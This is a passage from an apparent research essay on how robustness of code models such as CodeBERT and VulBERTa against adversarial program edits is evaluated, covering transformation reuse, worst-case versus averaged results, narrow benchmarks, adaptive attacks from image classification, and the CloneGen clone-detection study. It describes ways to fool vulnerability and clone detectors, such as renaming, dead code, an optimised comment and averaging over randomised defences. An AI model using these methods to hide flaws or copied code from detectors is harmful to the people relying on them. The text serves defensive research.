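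Defenders could avoid this by testing on another group's edits, but those edits are hard to reuse. Hort and colleagues tried to apply published transformations to Devign. They found 28 publications with 94 different transformations, but nine of the publications shared no code. Of the other 19, seven had tools that worked on C or C++, and four of those seven offered more than one transformation. These four supplied 39 transformations that could be applied to Devign, and 16 remained after a manual check.

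Many of the failures came from moving a tool to code it was not written for. Some functions in Devign contain assembly code, which RoPGen's renaming tool did not handle. Other tools expected a whole file, or a second file whose style they could copy. One transformation moved a variable's declaration into a loop without checking whether later code still needed it. The following lines, written for illustration, show the problem:

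```c
/* Before */
int i;
for (i = 0; i < n; i++) total += values[i];
for (i = 0; i < n; i++) values[i] = 0;

/* After: the second loop uses an i that no longer exists */
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) total += values[i];
for (i = 0; i < n; i++) values[i] = 0;
```

A mistake like this can damage a defence as well as a test. Adversarial training gives the edited program the label of the original, so if the edit removes a flaw, the model learns from a wrong label.

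The 16 remaining transformations may also contain errors, because Hort and colleagues inspected at most 20 edited functions for each. If a transformation breaks one function in 20, the probability that a random sample of 20 contains no broken functions is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. Hort and colleagues call for a shared library of transformations with proofs of correctness, which would remove this uncertainty.

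Most of the 16 were also of little use for testing. Four, which changed white space, comments or dead code, could be applied to every function in the test set, and one that split or merged variable initialisations could be applied to 60%. The rest applied to few functions, some to only three of the 2,732. A defender who borrows published edits therefore ends up mostly with shallow ones. Anyone who wants to test rewritten loops on C code may have to write and check the tool from scratch, which is much more work than reusing the training edits.

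### Comparing attacks on undefended models

Researchers who design a new attack have to compare it with earlier ones, and the earlier results are for ordinary CodeBERT and related models. The simplest fair comparison is to attack the same models again. But the attack that works best on an undefended model may not work best on a hardened one. RoPGen's hiding attack beat the untargeted tree search on the original authorship models, but the order reversed once the models had been trained with RoPGen. A researcher who tested only the original models would have chosen the attack that is less effective against the defence.

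Strong attacks are also hard to compare on undefended models. In vulnerability detection, CODA and Strike both have success rates close to the maximum, so the five-point difference between them does not show which would do better against a more robust model.

The evaluation gaps probably return in large part because hardened models are hard to obtain. Hort and colleagues listed the 12 entries for vulnerability detection on the CodeXGLUE leaderboard and found downloadable fine-tuned versions of only two models, VulBERTa and PLBART, neither of which is hardened. An attacker who wants to test a defence usually has to train the defended model first, which can take more than a day with RoPGen.

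Publication incentives may also contribute. Raising an attack's success rate from 93% to 98% on a well-known model is a clear result, but the same attack may look unimpressive on a hardened model. Defenders also have little to gain from looking for attacks that defeat their own methods. This explanation is an inference from the pattern of tests, without direct evidence.

### Why stored examples remain popular

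Some defenders generate adversarial examples once and fine-tune on them, which takes less computation than producing new ones throughout training. Yang and colleagues list lower clean accuracy as a side effect of at least some forms of adversarial training, but do not list it for training on a fixed set. A defender who has stored examples for training can hold some back for testing without generating more.

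The computation required does not explain every evaluation gap. A new attack search against EnBecome's vote would be slow, but one against the detectors retrained on Strike would have needed little computation compared with the experiments that Duan and colleagues did run.

A stored set is also better than a new search for comparing how well two defences correct known errors. Two defences tested on the same 500 programs face the same difficulty, whereas the results of a new search vary with its settings and with chance.

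The result can mislead readers who take it as a measure of robustness, because a stored set cannot reveal new weaknesses, such as the weakness to renaming that Sun and colleagues found after adversarial fine-tuning. Reviews then repeat the conclusion without the test conditions. For example, the introduction to the review by Chen and colleagues describes adversarial training as an effective defence against adversarial attacks, but its effectiveness depends on which attack is used next.

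### Averages over attacks

Suppose three teams each harden the same detector, one against renaming, one against dead code and one against rewritten loops. Each hardened model labels the same 1,000 functions correctly before any attack. Each figure in this invented table is the percentage of those functions that the model still labels correctly after the attack. The last column gives the percentage it still labels correctly after all three attacks.

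| Defence trained on | Renaming | Dead code | Rewritten loops | Mean | All three attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming | 90 | 40 | 65 | 65.0 | 31 |
| Dead code | 45 | 88 | 60 | 64.3 | 33 |
| Rewritten loops | 50 | 55 | 92 | 65.7 | 38 |

Between 31% and 38% of the labels stay unchanged against an attacker who can try each edit in turn, since only one edit has to work. The average over all nine combinations of defence and attack is 65%. If each team reported only the attack it trained against, the three papers would give 90%, 88% and 92%, and the problem would appear nearly solved.

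The order of these three summaries does not depend on the invented figures. If $S_k$ is the set of functions whose labels survive attack $k$ and $N$ is the number of functions, then

$$\frac{|S_1\cap S_2\cap S_3|}{N}\;\le\;\min_k\frac{|S_k|}{N}\;\le\;\frac{1}{3}\sum_{k}\frac{|S_k|}{N}$$

Adding a weak attack makes the average more misleading. Suppose a fourth attack only changes white space, and 99% of the labels survive it. The mean for the model trained on renaming rises from 65.0% to 73.5%, although the model has not changed. The share of labels that survive every attack stays at 31% or falls.

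Readers can rarely work out the worst case from published averages, because it depends on whether the attacks succeed on the same functions. With EnBecome, the strongest of the three attacks on defect detection succeeded 11.7% of the time. If all three rates were measured on the same functions, an attacker who tried all three attacks would succeed on at least 11.7% of them. If no two attacks succeeded on the same function, the rate would be the sum of the three, 29.2%. For RoPGen, the same calculation gives a range from 23.3% to 65.3%. The two ranges overlap, so these figures do not prove that EnBecome is better against an attacker who can try all three attacks, although it probably is.

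To narrow such a range, researchers need the outcome for each function under each attack. Asgari and colleagues recommend that authors publish their raw predictions, which would let anyone calculate these outcomes. Of the eight cases, only the work on language models has a measure designed for this purpose, called complete resistance.

### The same few models and datasets

The review by Asgari and colleagues shows how narrow the evidence was up to September 2024. The percentages and counts in the table refer to the 45 papers in the review.

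| | Studied most | Studied little or not at all |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Clone detection and function naming, 29% each | Code completion, 9%; code repair, 4.5% |
| Edits | Renaming, 86.5%; dead code, 64.5% | Comments and library calls, 6% each |
| Models | CodeBERT, 15 papers; GraphCodeBERT, 12 | Codex and GitHub Copilot, 1 each |
| Languages | Java, 33 papers; Python, 19 | JavaScript, 5; C#, 4 |
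| Datasets | CodeSearchNet, 12 papers; java-small, 7 | HumanEval, a set of programming problems, 0 |

Asgari and colleagues attribute the choice of tasks mainly to the available benchmarks. Clone detection has BigCloneBench, and function naming has the Java collections released with code2vec. They attribute the choice of edits to convenience, and warn that relying on easy edits may hide weaknesses that only harder ones expose.

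Research on comments supports this warning. Comments are easy to edit, but they appear in only 6% of the reviewed studies according to the review's table, or 9% according to its text. Researchers may have skipped them because deleting a comment seems too trivial to be a test. Two years later, a single optimised comment hid most of the flaws that one language model had detected. The models had changed by then, and the standard list of edits came from work on older ones.

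Reusing datasets also makes the evidence less independent than the number of papers suggests. SPACE, ALERT, CODA, and Risse and Böhme all used Devign. If its labels or two source projects are unusual, all four sets of results share the same distortion. Old and newer models also score similarly on Devign. In the leaderboard figures that Hort and colleagues collected, code2vec scores 62.48%, slightly more than CodeBERT, and the best entry reaches 69.29%.

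Even the count of datasets is uncertain. The review lists three papers that use Defects4J, a collection of Java bugs. One of them appears to be the SPACE paper, which calls its data Defects4J but describes it as Devign, and the review seems to have copied the label.

Some of this repetition is justified, because a new defence for an unfamiliar model on a private dataset could not be compared with anything. Familiar benchmarks only become a problem when nobody checks whether the conclusions hold elsewhere. For example, EnBecome's vote over misspelt names left CodeBERT's accuracy almost unchanged, but Hort and colleagues got a different result when they had VulBERTa vote over the original function and copies made with the 16 edits that had passed their check. The majority vote lowered accuracy from 64.7% to about 51%, below the 54% that a model would get by calling every function safe. The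 effect of voting on accuracy therefore needs to be measured for each combination of model and edits.

### What happened to defences for image classifiers

The same problem appeared earlier in image classification. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference, all presented as robust to white-box attacks but without proof. Seven relied on what they called obfuscated gradients. These defences left the classifier's errors in place but made the gradient useless for finding them, for example by adding a processing step without a derivative or randomly changing the image before classifying it.

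Athalye and colleagues designed attacks for each obstacle. For a step without a derivative, they ran the real step forwards and used a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient. For a random step, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. These attacks completely broke six of the seven defences and partly broke the seventh. The two defences that did not obscure their gradients were both forms of adversarial training.

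Defenders then began to include adaptive attacks in their own papers. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still got past all 13 of the published defences they examined, even though the designers had tried adaptive attacks on each one. The new attacks were often simpler than those in the original papers, but each was built around how the defence worked. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and need careful tuning for every defence. If that holds for code, rerunning ALERT or Strike unchanged on a hardened model is a necessary test but not a sufficient one.

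Several defences for code closely resemble the ones that failed. EnBecome changes its input at random before classifying it, and an attacker can average over the random copies, much as Athalye and colleagues did. Purifiers such as EP-Shield add a step without a derivative. The adversarially trained seq2seq and ClawSAT were tested only against attacks that follow gradients, so obscured gradients could explain part of their apparent robustness.

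Other parts of the lesson carry over less well. Many attacks on code models don't use gradients, so hiding the gradient protects against fewer of them. But a failed attack is weaker evidence of robustness for code than for images, because a search that jumps from one program to another can easily miss the most damaging one.

The cases differ most in what a defence claims. Image researchers usually agree on a limit for how far each pixel may change, and Athalye and colleagues broke most of the defences within the limits their designers had set, so those claims were wrong. For code, each paper has its own list of permitted edits. If an attacker adds comments to defeat a defence designed against renaming, the original claim may still be true. A later attack on a code model can therefore mean either that the earlier defence never worked or that it worked on a problem too narrow to matter. Telling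 which is true requires a new search for attacks that uses only the original edits.

### When there is no attacker

Much of this criticism assumes that someone is trying to fool the model, but many of the papers have another purpose. Asgari and colleagues found that authors variously describe the same practice as metamorphic testing, counterfactual examples, adversarial attack or obfuscation. One reason they give for testing robustness is that a model may treat programmers differently because of their coding styles, even though those programmers are not trying to fool it. Even a white-box attack need not represent a real attacker, since Yang and colleagues describe its usual role as testing a model under extreme conditions and checking defences.

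*Challenging Machine Learning-based Clone Detectors via Semantic-preserving Code Transformations* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2021) presents CloneGen, a tool that applies 15 simple edits to programs, such as renaming variables, splitting constants into sums and turning `for` loops into `while` loops. Each possible edit is either on or off, which gives $2^{45}$ combinations for one short example program. CloneGen searches these combinations with random search, a genetic algorithm, a sampling method and a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. It then pairs each program with its edited version and checks whether a clone detector still recognises the two as equivalent.

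Three detectors with accuracies above 95% on the original data missed 40.1%, 32.9% and 44.2% of the clone pairs produced by the reinforcement-learning search. Zhang and colleagues then used the generated clones for adversarial training. Afterwards, the two stronger detectors still missed some of the pairs produced by the search. ASTNN missed 13.2%, down from 40.1%, and TBCCD missed 15.8%, down from 32.9%.

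For a company that wants to find duplicated code in its own software, a fall from 40.1% to 13.2% is useful information, and a fixed set of edited programs is a sensible way to measure it. The set works like a regression test, which developers rerun after each change to check that old errors have not returned. An average is also the right summary here, as long as its weights reflect how often each kind of edit occurs in practice.

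The invented table shows how much the purpose matters. Suppose that 80% of the differences between honest programmers' versions are changed names, 15% are extra code and 5% are different loops. The expected share of labels that survive is then

$$0.80\times 90+0.15\times 40+0.05\times 65\approx 81\%$$

for the model trained on renaming, compared with 52% for the model trained on dead code and 53% for the one trained on loops. The company should choose the first model. Someone who expects an attacker should choose the third, which keeps 38% of its labels under all three attacks, compared with 31% for the first. The same nine measurements support both choices, and neither answer is wrong.

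This defence of fixed sets has limits. The weights have to come from real code, and a tool that applies every rule wherever it can does not reproduce how people program. Many tasks also have both kinds of user. Zhang and colleagues mention intellectual property violations among the problems copied code can cause, and a person who copies code without permission has a reason to disguise it. That person can keep editing until the detector misses the copy, so the 13.2% does not measure the risk they pose. The defence is weaker for papers on vulnerability detection, because they usually justify their work by the harm an attacker could do.
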